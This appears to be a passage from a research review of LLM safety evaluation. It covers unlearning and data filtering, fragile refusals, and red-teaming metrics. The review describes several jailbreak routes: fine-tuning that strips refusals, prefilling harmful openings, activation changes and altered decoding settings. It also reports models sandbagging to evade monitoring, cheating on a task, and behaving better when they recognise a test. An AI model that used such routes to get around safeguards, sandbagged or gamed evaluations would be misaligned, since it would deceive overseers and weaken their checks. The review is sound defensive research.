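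O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects after it has learned them. When they trained a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia text, much of its biological knowledge soon came back, but the filtered models did not improve. General encyclopedia articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model specialist facts about pathogens, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

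Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a stricter version of this test in 2024. They trained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Most of the lost accuracy returned, which suggests that the knowledge had been withheld.

The filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and the two defences complemented each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A model that lacks hazardous knowledge can therefore still help someone who has found the right document, although that person may not need much help.

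Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained on text with toxic content removed were not consistently harder to retrain to behave harmfully. They suggest that knowing how to culture a virus requires precise information found in few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere. Removing hazardous knowledge therefore wouldn't teach a model to refuse, and some exposure to harmful text may help it recognise what to refuse.

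Rathi and Radford found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow. On medical text, their largest model trained with individual medical tokens removed performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation, perhaps because documents on other subjects still contained some medical text. The claim that a model never saw the material is therefore nearly always only approximately true.

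### How fast a model relearns

A refusal depends on one decision, and a small change to the prompt or the weights can reverse it. Retraining is a much broader search because every step adjusts many weights in whatever direction makes the missing answers more probable. It should therefore quickly recover knowledge that is present but blocked. Restoring withheld knowledge should take much less new information, measured by description length, than teaching absent knowledge. Slow relearning is evidence that the knowledge is gone, because most forms of withholding would allow fast relearning.

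The shape of the learning curve during retraining can also help show whether knowledge is gone or withheld. Rathi and Radford used RMU to unlearn medicine from an unfiltered model, which left it much worse on medical text than their filtered models. When they retrained it, its loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up with an ordinary model than the model filtered by token did. But it needed only 1.5 times fewer than the model filtered by whole document, so relearning speed did not always clearly distinguish the two cases.

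Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a bigger problem for this test. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, took one step that made some of those documents less probable. They then retrained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it took to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows their results for models with about one billion parameters. The middle column shows how much higher each model's loss on medical questions was than the unfiltered model's before retraining.

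| Method | Extra loss on medical questions | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing medical tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pre-training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model was trained on more medical text than the model with filtering alone, though only to make that text less probable, and it still relearned 20 times more slowly. Slow relearning can therefore come from trained resistance as well as from missing knowledge. Initial performance was an even worse guide to whether the knowledge was gone. The RMU model did worst on medical questions but relearned almost 14 times faster than the suppressed one. In a smaller model, one variant of suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 and another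 by only 0.47, yet the two took almost the same amount of retraining to undo.

All of these amounts are small. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. This may be partly because predicting medical papers well depends as much on their style as on their facts, and style is quick to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, which may be why their filtered models resisted retraining for so much longer.

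Rosati and colleagues show in theory why the speed at which a model learns a task can't by itself measure what the model already knew. Suppose a model's output is a × b × x, and the correct output is x, which is always 1 or −1. The model always outputs 0 if a = 0 and b = 1, and also if a and b are both 0. Neither version contains any information about the right answer, and both give the same output for every input. But under gradient descent, the usual method of training, the first can learn the task perfectly in a single step, while the second never learns it because its gradient is zero.

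Rosati and colleagues found signs of the same effect in the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rescaling some of the weights left every answer unchanged but altered how fast the models learned. With one rescaling, the filtered model learned its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one, and with another, the unfiltered model learned more slowly. They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artefact of how the weights are scaled. That conclusion is too strong for a test with three runs of fewer than 300 updates, and the filtered model still did somewhat worse on questions outside its training set. But studies of relearning should try several scalings and training methods and report the fastest recovery.

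### Why no test can prove absence

Every test covers only some prompts, samples and training runs, and an untried one might succeed. Suppose a model reveals an answer only after a random password of twelve letters. There are about 95 million billion such passwords, so a billion attempts would have about a one in a hundred million chance of finding it. Retraining without the password might recover the answer easily, but someone could hide an ability in a way that resists retraining too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe their attacks as giving only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

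Testers can support a narrower claim by retraining both the model and a similar one that never saw the material. If both learn it equally fast under the strongest available methods, any knowledge left in the first model gives an attacker no measurable advantage. An attacker may still be able to do the retraining. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and are only a fairly harmless substitute for the dangerous material itself.

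## Does the safe behaviour last when the model is changed?

Retraining can also remove refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Companies often train a finished model further on data unrelated to safety, to make it better at mathematics or database queries. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused nearly every harmful request and trained them on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while a comparable model given the same amount of training lost only about 10% of its accuracy on science questions.

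This is why possessed safe behaviour has to survive further training, but only a modest amount, because enough training could remove almost anything from a model. If a small, unrelated change removes the refusals and leaves most other abilities intact, very little in the model was maintaining them.

### Is a fragile disposition still a real one?

Someone might say that a model's refusals of harmful requests are real even if further training would remove them, because that training just produces a different model. Similarly, a piano can be in tune today even if moving it across the room would put it out of tune. On this view, durability is worth having but is not part of what it means to have safe behaviour now.

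How much this matters in practice depends on who can change the model. Users of a closed model can send prompts but can't alter its weights, so fragile refusals may protect them as well as firm ones until someone retrains it. A customer may do so, because some developers sell fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) as a service. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on database queries raised the success rate of attacks from 0% to 12.4%. Someone who thinks fragile refusals are real would say that the original model was safe and the customised one is not, while someone who counts durability as part of possession would say that the original never fully possessed the behaviour. The developer has to test every customised version in either case.

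The first view is much less reassuring when the weights are public, because it supports a claim only about the released version, and anyone who downloads the model can change it. A claim that the model will stay safe has to cover deliberate attempts to make it unsafe, which are a harsher test than training on mathematics. But training on harmful answers directly teaches a model to comply, so a loss of refusals there is weaker evidence that they were fragile to begin with than a loss after training on mathematics.

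### Refusals lost while learning mathematics

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that developers had trained further on mathematics, code and similar problems. Yong and Bach gave the models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. Attack success was under 5% before this further training and between 60% and 95% afterwards.

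They then asked the retrained models whether the same requests were safe or unsafe. The models correctly classified them as unsafe 95% to 99% of the time.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that a model can still recognise harmful requests after losing its safe behaviour. It compares models before and after a known change, and no jailbreak disguised the requests. The training data doesn't obviously explain why the models complied, either. The safe behaviour of one model, s1.1, went from default to latent after fine-tuning on only 1,000 problems, and Yong and Bach found none of the model's usual excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in that data.

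The classification test included no harmless requests, so the written reasoning is better evidence. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into answering, it had first correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, without being asked to. But reasoning that overrides a noted risk accounted for only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks.

Recognition of harm also seems to weaken while the model reasons. Yong and Bach measured compliance and perceived harm along two directions in s1.1's activations. A sentence that made an excuse for the user raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9. Both scores barely changed when they had the model write a sentence without an excuse at the same point. Raising the harm score again after an excuse made the model refuse more often. A model that labels a request "unsafe" when asked afresh may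 therefore perceive less harm in it partway through its reasoning.

Preventing the loss took little data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from its original starting point with 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into the 1,000 problems. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and was no worse at mathematics. About 37% of its safe answers still came after reasoning that contained excuses, so it had become less inclined to act on them. This experiment did not test whether refusals could be restored as easily after they had been lost.

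### Equally safe on the surface

Two models can refuse the same requests even though a much smaller change would make one of them comply. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built such pairs from three small open models. They trained a copy of each model to keep refusing as before, but to comply when someone made a small, specific change to its activations. They call the copies dissociated models.

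Ordinary tests could not distinguish the copies from the originals. The copies refused harmful requests at least as often as the originals did, and ready-made jailbreaks showed no consistent difference between them. A probe trained on an original model gave nearly identical scores on its copy. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what such tests can certify and what a change to the model can bring out.

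They used two tests of whether the safe behaviour lasts. First, they searched for a small change to the activations, within a fixed limit, that would make the model comply with harmful requests. Second, they trained the models on harmful answers and counted the steps until a model complied with 80% of harmful requests.

| Model | Compliance under a small internal change: original | Dissociated copy | Training steps to 80% compliance: original | Dissociated copy |
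|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 16.7 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 25 | 5 |

Random changes of the same size produced compliance at most 12% of the time, so the copies weren't sensitive to just any disturbance. They also failed sooner when the harmful training data came from a source that wasn't used to build them. The researchers checked only every five steps, so the copies may have failed earlier than the table shows.

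The original models' safe behaviour was also fragile. At four examples per step, 40 to 100 harmful examples were enough to undo their refusals, and the original Qwen model complied almost half the time under the internal change.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately put the weakness into these models, and they say their result proves only that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. When they ran similar tests on four released models with safety training, none showed a large gap. The clearest sign of the weakness was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests when they pushed its activations in a harmful direction and 8 when they pushed them in a random one.

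Most of these tests require access to the model's internals, so the gap matters most for models whose weights are public. But prompts alone may also be able to exploit it. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded on 52% of 25 requests against the dissociated Llama model and on 16% against the original.

### How many tokens deep does safety training go?

Refusals may be easy to remove because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, published in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer to each. At every position k in an answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model:

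D(k) = Σ P_safe(v) × log [P_safe(v) / P_base(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Both models are given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose the safety-trained model starts a refusal with probability 0.95 and the base model with probability 0.10. If the only other way to begin is to comply, D(1) is about 2.0 nats. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the safety-trained model might break off with probability 0.03 and the base model with probability 0.02, and D would be about 0.002 nats. The safety-trained model would continue the answer much as the base model would.

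The Llama 2 and Gemma models both followed this pattern, with far higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the success rate of attacks on the safety-trained models from near zero to over 50%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training on complete refusals can still have a shallow effect. Each token in a training example has its score pushed up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model rarely starts with "I cannot", so p is low and the push is strong. Once those words are there, the base model can already predict much of the rest of the refusal, so p is higher and the push is weaker.

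Their theorem assumes that p gets close to 1 after the opening. In the two Llama base models they measured, p rose sharply but levelled off at around 0.5, which would still leave half the maximum push. The explanation probably accounts for part of the pattern, but the models must have been learning something from the later tokens too.

### Training refusals to go deeper

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training response began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When the model's answer was started with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, attack success fell from 57.0% before this training to 4.5% after it. The model also stayed safer than the original when they later trained it on harmless data, but training on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

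Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Any-Depth Alignment*, that the problem persists. Claude Sonnet 4, then a strong model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Models trained with Qi's remedy did better at first but got worse as the harmful text grew longer.

Researchers have since tried several ways to make safety training affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Lyu and colleagues train a model to return to refusing after harmful text anywhere in its answer. They use the hardest of several randomly placed examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) starts with pairs of safe and unsafe answers that the model already tells apart well, then moves on to harder pairs. Compared with the same kind of training in random order, this lowered attack success by 16.5 percentage points across five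 jailbreak methods and extended the effect of training beyond the first few tokens.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the refusal direction from the activations at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer fell from 86.8% to 0.4%. The success rate of a jailbreak that disguises requests as code fell from 87.1% to 0.2%, but on Mistral this jailbreak still succeeded 73.5% of the time. The Llama model also refused 28.5% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, though ordinary refusal training led to more of these refusals (39.5%).

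Other methods have the model make the safety decision explicitly. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, train the model to reassess the request and its own text as it writes, which adds less than 20% overhead. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the decision near the start of the response but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an assessment of the request. The resulting model diverges from an unaligned version throughout the assessment, and most strongly around the decision.

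Fine-tuning may easily remove a model's ability to refuse late in an answer. Xie and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their study, but *Any-Depth Alignment* tested it on a Gemma model with Qi's remedy. Before fine-tuning, the model refused about 90% of the time when it was 100 tokens into a harmful answer. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut that to 10%.

In the same study, the model's internal signal of harm lasted much longer. Zhang and colleagues paused the model at intervals, inserted the marker that normally opens its turn, and used a linear probe on the activations there to decide whether to stop the answer. After 1,000 steps of harmless training, this method still stopped more than 99% of the harmful answers. The probe was much less useful before the answer began, so it may mostly detect harmful text already in the answer. Like a selector, the probe offers no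 protection once the weights are public.

### Is safety that is easy to draw out also easy to remove?

If safety training only switches on an ability the model already had, the safe behaviour would probably be fragile, because a similarly small amount of training should be able to switch it off. This doesn't necessarily follow, though, because reversing a change can take a different amount of effort from making it, as with a self-locking door that shuts with a push but needs a key to open.

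Some of the best evidence for symmetry comes from repairing models that have lost their refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues trained such models on one harmful request paired with a refusal, repeated ten times. The table shows attack success at each stage for models that had lost their refusals through training on either 100 harmful examples or the harmless task of summarising conversations.

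| Model | Original | After harmful examples | Then one safe example | After summarising task | Then one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

They explain this by comparing the directions in which each kind of training pushes the weights. The safety example pushed mainly along a few directions, nearly opposite to those of the harmful training. If the same few directions control both the loss and the recovery of safe behaviour, a little training can have a large effect on either.

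Guo and colleagues also restored refusals with a few safety examples, and they examined what had survived inside the model. After harmless training, the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher.

Refusal may also depend on a limited part of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair, copying the feed-forward weights (which process each token separately) brought back 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three benchmarks, while copying the attention weights brought back 5, 2 and 10. But these models have more than four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the difference is less striking than it looks. The most useful single block to copy was in the middle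 of the network, whereas Guo and colleagues traced the loss of refusal mainly to the final layers.

The repairs don't show that a model with no earlier safety training could learn safe behaviour as easily. All the models in the table had already been through their developers' safety training, and relearning is often faster than learning for the first time, as it is for hazardous knowledge. The single-example repair also had the advantage of an algorithm that chose the example from 256 candidates, partly by how closely the repaired model would match the original safe one. The study's main measures didn't include harmless requests that sound harmful, so the repaired models may have become too cautious about those, although they did as well as before on ordinary tasks.

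Training on examples with no safety content can remove refusals by accident, but the repairs used examples chosen to bring refusals back. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a partial exception, a repair that needs no safety data and removes only the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that looks like random noise. This repair recovered refusals that Llama models had lost through training on harmless data, which suggests that the training hadn't erased them. But undoing part of the weight change also moves a model back towards its original weights, so we should expect some recovery anyway.

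A competing theory predicts that safe behaviour should take much less data to remove than to install. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls a model elastic if a simple procedure can reverse its alignment with far less data than the alignment used. The reasoning, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), is that each body of training data influences the model in proportion to its size, and there is far more pre-training data than safety data. This fits the speed at which refusals disappear, but not their recovery from a single example, which the strong influence of pre-training should have made difficult.

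Fragility also depends on how someone retrains the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens of an answer. Attacks then succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Both runs started from the same safety-trained model, so how easily its refusals could be drawn out can't explain the difference. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose this penalty on its customers, but people who download public weights can train without it.

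Most of this evidence concerns plainly worded requests. One safe example may be enough to restore a refusal the model used to give, but resisting disguised requests can also require judgement the model never had. Neither *Safety at One Shot* nor *When Safety Routing Breaks* shows that a few examples can supply that judgement.

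## What should red-teaming measure?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. Red-teamers of language models often try each prompt once and report the attack success rate. That rate doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying, and it does little to help a developer choose a fix.

### One safe answer or one unsafe one

If we draw eight responses to the jailbreak prompt that gets a safe answer three times in ten, the best-of-N formula gives a 94% chance that at least one is safe and a 99.99% chance that at least one is unsafe. A developer who selects a safe response from the eight and an attacker who retries up to eight times for an unsafe one will therefore both nearly always succeed with the same model.

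When the developer selects and the attacker retries, the attacker has the advantage. Suppose the selector is perfect, so an attempt succeeds only if all eight responses are unsafe. Each attempt then succeeds 5.8% of the time instead of 70%, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is still 95%. Drawing 16 responses per attempt would lower that chance to 15% but take twice the compute. Real selectors also make mistakes, and if one lets an unsafe response through in 1% of attempts, the attacker has at least a 39% chance over fifty attempts, however many responses the selector chooses from.

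An attacker who makes many attempts also has to recognise which answers are useful. Anyone can judge abusive text at a glance, but someone with no training in chemistry can't tell correct instructions from plausible wrong ones, and more attempts produce more of both. Code is easier to check because the attacker can run it. A high success rate over many attempts is therefore probably more worrying for cyberattacks than for chemistry.

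### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making a thousand attempts on every request takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, SABER, that predicts the result from far fewer attempts.

Each request has its own probability θ that a single attempt succeeds. SABER assumes that, across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). Testers make n attempts on each request, count the successes, and choose the α and β that make those counts most probable. A request with no successes in 100 attempts can therefore still have a small risk.

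Let ASR@N be the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. For large N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that the attacker has not yet broken shrinks as N^(−α), so a larger α means that risk grows faster. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite at one point, but their formula is clear.) The version that usually worked best starts from the measured rate after n attempts:

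ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The two invented models below each fail on 1% of single attempts. Model A's risk is spread over many requests (α = 1, β = 99), and Model B's is concentrated in a few (α = 0.1, β = 9.9).

| Attempts per request | Model A: requests broken | Model B: requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 37.3% |

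A simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true risk. After 100 attempts, it would assign zero risk to the half of Model A's requests that were still unbroken, and so predict that about 50% would be broken after 1,000 attempts instead of 91%. SABER's second formula gives 37.8% for Model B, which is very close. It is less accurate for Model A, where it gives 95%, because it works well only when N is much larger than β. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for such cases.

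SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. With 100 attempts per request, its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Its largest error was 6.05 points, a prediction of 82.5% against a true figure of 88.6%. With only 50 attempts per request, the average error rose only to 2.3 points.

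The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts, so a developer who compared them on single attempts would have put the wrong one first. On GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker model succeeded more often on the first attempt than simple random changes to the text of a request. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the attacker model.

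SABER's main weakness is that a Beta distribution gives every request some risk, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as N grows. At very large N, a model that never fails on some requests would look worse than it is. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

A "success" here is also a judge's verdict, which can be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, it will report a false success on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts, even for a model that never fails. With the random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. Requests with only one or two reported successes are the most likely to be misjudged, so people should check those.

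### Settings that change the result

The risk on each request also depends on how the software picks tokens. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri et al., 2026) defines a "jailbreak oracle" as a procedure that determines whether any unsafe answer to a prompt exceeds a set likelihood under given decoding settings. The paper's program approximates this oracle by sampling ten answers and then searching less probable continuations.

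For Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings, the program found unsafe answers to 24% of 128 harmful prompts. With top-k sampling, it found them for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. The default method, top-p, can discard everything except the openings of refusals when a refusal is very probable. Top-k always keeps the k most probable tokens, so some alternatives remain however improbable they are. For 30 of the prompts, the program found unsafe answers under every setting except the default.

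These figures show that unsafe answers exist but don't measure how often they appear. At the default settings, ordinary sampling with the same amount of generated text found unsafe answers to only 11.7% of the prompts. Lin and colleagues describe their threshold as roughly one jailbreak in 10,000 generations, but they set it relative to the probability of a typical answer, so it isn't a frequency. The 90% figure is best read as the worst case when someone controls the decoding, as anyone with the weights does. The 24% is a minimum, because the search ran out of time on most of the prompts.

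Testing only the most probable answer can miss a lot of risk. Lin and colleagues tested prompts that an automated attack had written for Qwen 3. Only 13% worked under greedy decoding, but their search found unsafe answers to 47% of the same prompts.

Temperature also matters. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten responses to each at temperature 2. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the prompts in a single draw. Over ten draws, 14.5% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57% would have lost it at least once, so the losses were probably concentrated in certain prompts. Incoherent responses may explain part of the gap, since they count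 as lost refusals in the 8.1% but not in the 14.5% to 38%. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so losing the refusal was not always a failure.

Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy. The model starts its answer with greedy decoding, and if the opening matches a known refusal, the system returns the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals that survived to 98.3% with little delay, but it can't help with prompts that the model answers unsafely under greedy decoding.

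System prompts also affect red-teaming results. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers of closed models should therefore test every setting that customers can choose, while developers of open models should test the worst setting that anyone can find.

### From finding to repair

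Two models with the same attack success rate can need different repairs. To choose a repair, testers can examine the prompts on which a model failed and separately check what information it can provide when it doesn't refuse.

| Finding | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers are fairly common but not the default | Select among several answers, or train the model on its own safe ones | The model may start refusing harmless requests |
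| The model recognises the harm but answers anyway | Train it to act on that recognition | Disguises that prevent recognition will still work |
| The model shows no sign of recognising the harm | Add new examples that explain what is harmful | The model may learn only how those examples are phrased |
| The model refuses but still has hazardous knowledge | Use output filters, monitoring and restricted access, or filter the training data of future models | Filters and monitoring stop working if someone copies the weights |

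Suppose a model has failed on 200 prompts, and testers sample 50 more answers to each prompt. On 80 prompts, at least ten of the new answers are safe. On another 70, none are safe, but when asked, the model labels the request as harmful and a harmless version of it as harmless. On the remaining 50 prompts, the model gives no safe answers and doesn't label the request as harmful when asked.

Reinforcement learning could work directly on the 80, where there are safe answers to reward, but not on the other 120, where there are none. For the 70, the developer could first have the model write out its judgement, then train it to give an answer that follows from that judgement, as Safe Trigger did. The last 50 need examples from people or another model. A developer who knew only the attack success rate would probably train on all 200 in the same way.

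A finding that the model has hazardous knowledge calls for a different response, because more refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. Output filters and restricted access can still work after a jailbreak has defeated the refusal, but neither helps once the weights are public. The developer of an open model therefore has to deal with hazardous knowledge before release, and filtering the training data is the best-supported way to do that.

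### Arguing that a model can't, or that it won't

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One such argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing, even when a skilled person tries to make it. Another is that the model could do it, but refusals, filters or limits on access will prevent it.

A new jailbreak weakens the second argument but shouldn't affect the first, which doesn't depend on refusals. The first argument needs different and stronger evidence, because a model's failure at a task supports it only if the testers tried as hard as a capable attacker would to get the model to succeed.

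Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is in capability tests. A model that could solve 60 of 100 dangerous tasks but refuses half of them at random will solve only about 30. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which have little or no refusal training. For an open model, such a version also reasonably approximates what someone could produce from the released weights, since a little fine-tuning can remove refusals.

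In July 2026 Anthropic used both arguments when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run covert influence campaigns. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one by itself, and the fully trained model refused.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 divides the arguments differently. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Anthropic treats the model as having the abilities in its lower risk category, which concerns known weapons, and released it with expanded biological safeguards. It judged that the model lacks the abilities in the higher category, which concerns new weapons. A jailbreak that got past every safeguard would defeat the argument for the lower category, which relies on the safeguards, but not the argument for the higher one, which relies on the model's lack of ability.

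*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The case for Fable's general release therefore has to rest on its safeguards rather than on a lack of abilities that Mythos has.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability also needs a limit that the developer sets in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's evidence that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher biology category. In an exercise with expert teams, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 27 of 32 participants in two scenarios said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. The evidence therefore supports only the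 claim that the model can't yet make up for missing expertise. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but fairly asks what score would have changed it.

Removing refusals doesn't rule out sandbagging. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an earlier check in which Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, and look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and low effort. This check can only catch sandbagging that leaves visible signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform without being detected. That makes a poor test score weaker evidence of inability, although it isn't evidence that the model sandbags without such pressure.

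Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines both kinds of argument about a different danger, that a model might cause harm without anyone asking it to. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. If one claim is wrong, the others may still hold, unless they all depend on the same faulty tests.

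### Repeated attempts in recent system cards

OpenAI now reports how well a model resists repeated attempts by an attacker. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted to its replies. They had n attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the released product, and used attackers unlike those in the model's training. Astra did better than earlier models.

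This is a much better measure than a single-attempt rate, but it applies to the model without its safeguards. A developer should report the same curve for the complete product, which most attackers will face.

An attack success rate can be ambiguous even when it is reported with the number of attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cites a rate of 0.41% from Claude Fable 5's system card, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate is for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that any of the 200 attempts broke, the model is very robust. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and every scenario is equally vulnerable, then 200 attempts would break about 56% of scenarios.

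Finding no successful attack also means little unless the red team reports how many attempts it made. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Opus 5.5. If a red team makes 10,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 successes in a million attempts. Skilled attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent, and the real risk could be higher or lower.

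### When the model knows it is a test

A model may also behave better because it has recognised a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on how often models recognise tests and act on it. Investigators examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and a judge model scored whether Mythos treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

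Other developers' models also show evaluation awareness. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, which includes only cases where the awareness influenced a choice.

How much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test seems to vary between models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found a much larger effect for Claude Fable 5.2. The test was a task designed to tempt models into cheating, with one added sentence telling the model that the environment measured its behaviour. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to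 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than harmful requests.

If jailbreak tests have the same problem, a model could look several times safer to a red team than it is in use. Its safe behaviour would also depend on the model treating the prompt as a test, and might be only latent otherwise. Red teams can check for this by running the same prompts with and without signs of a test and reporting the difference.

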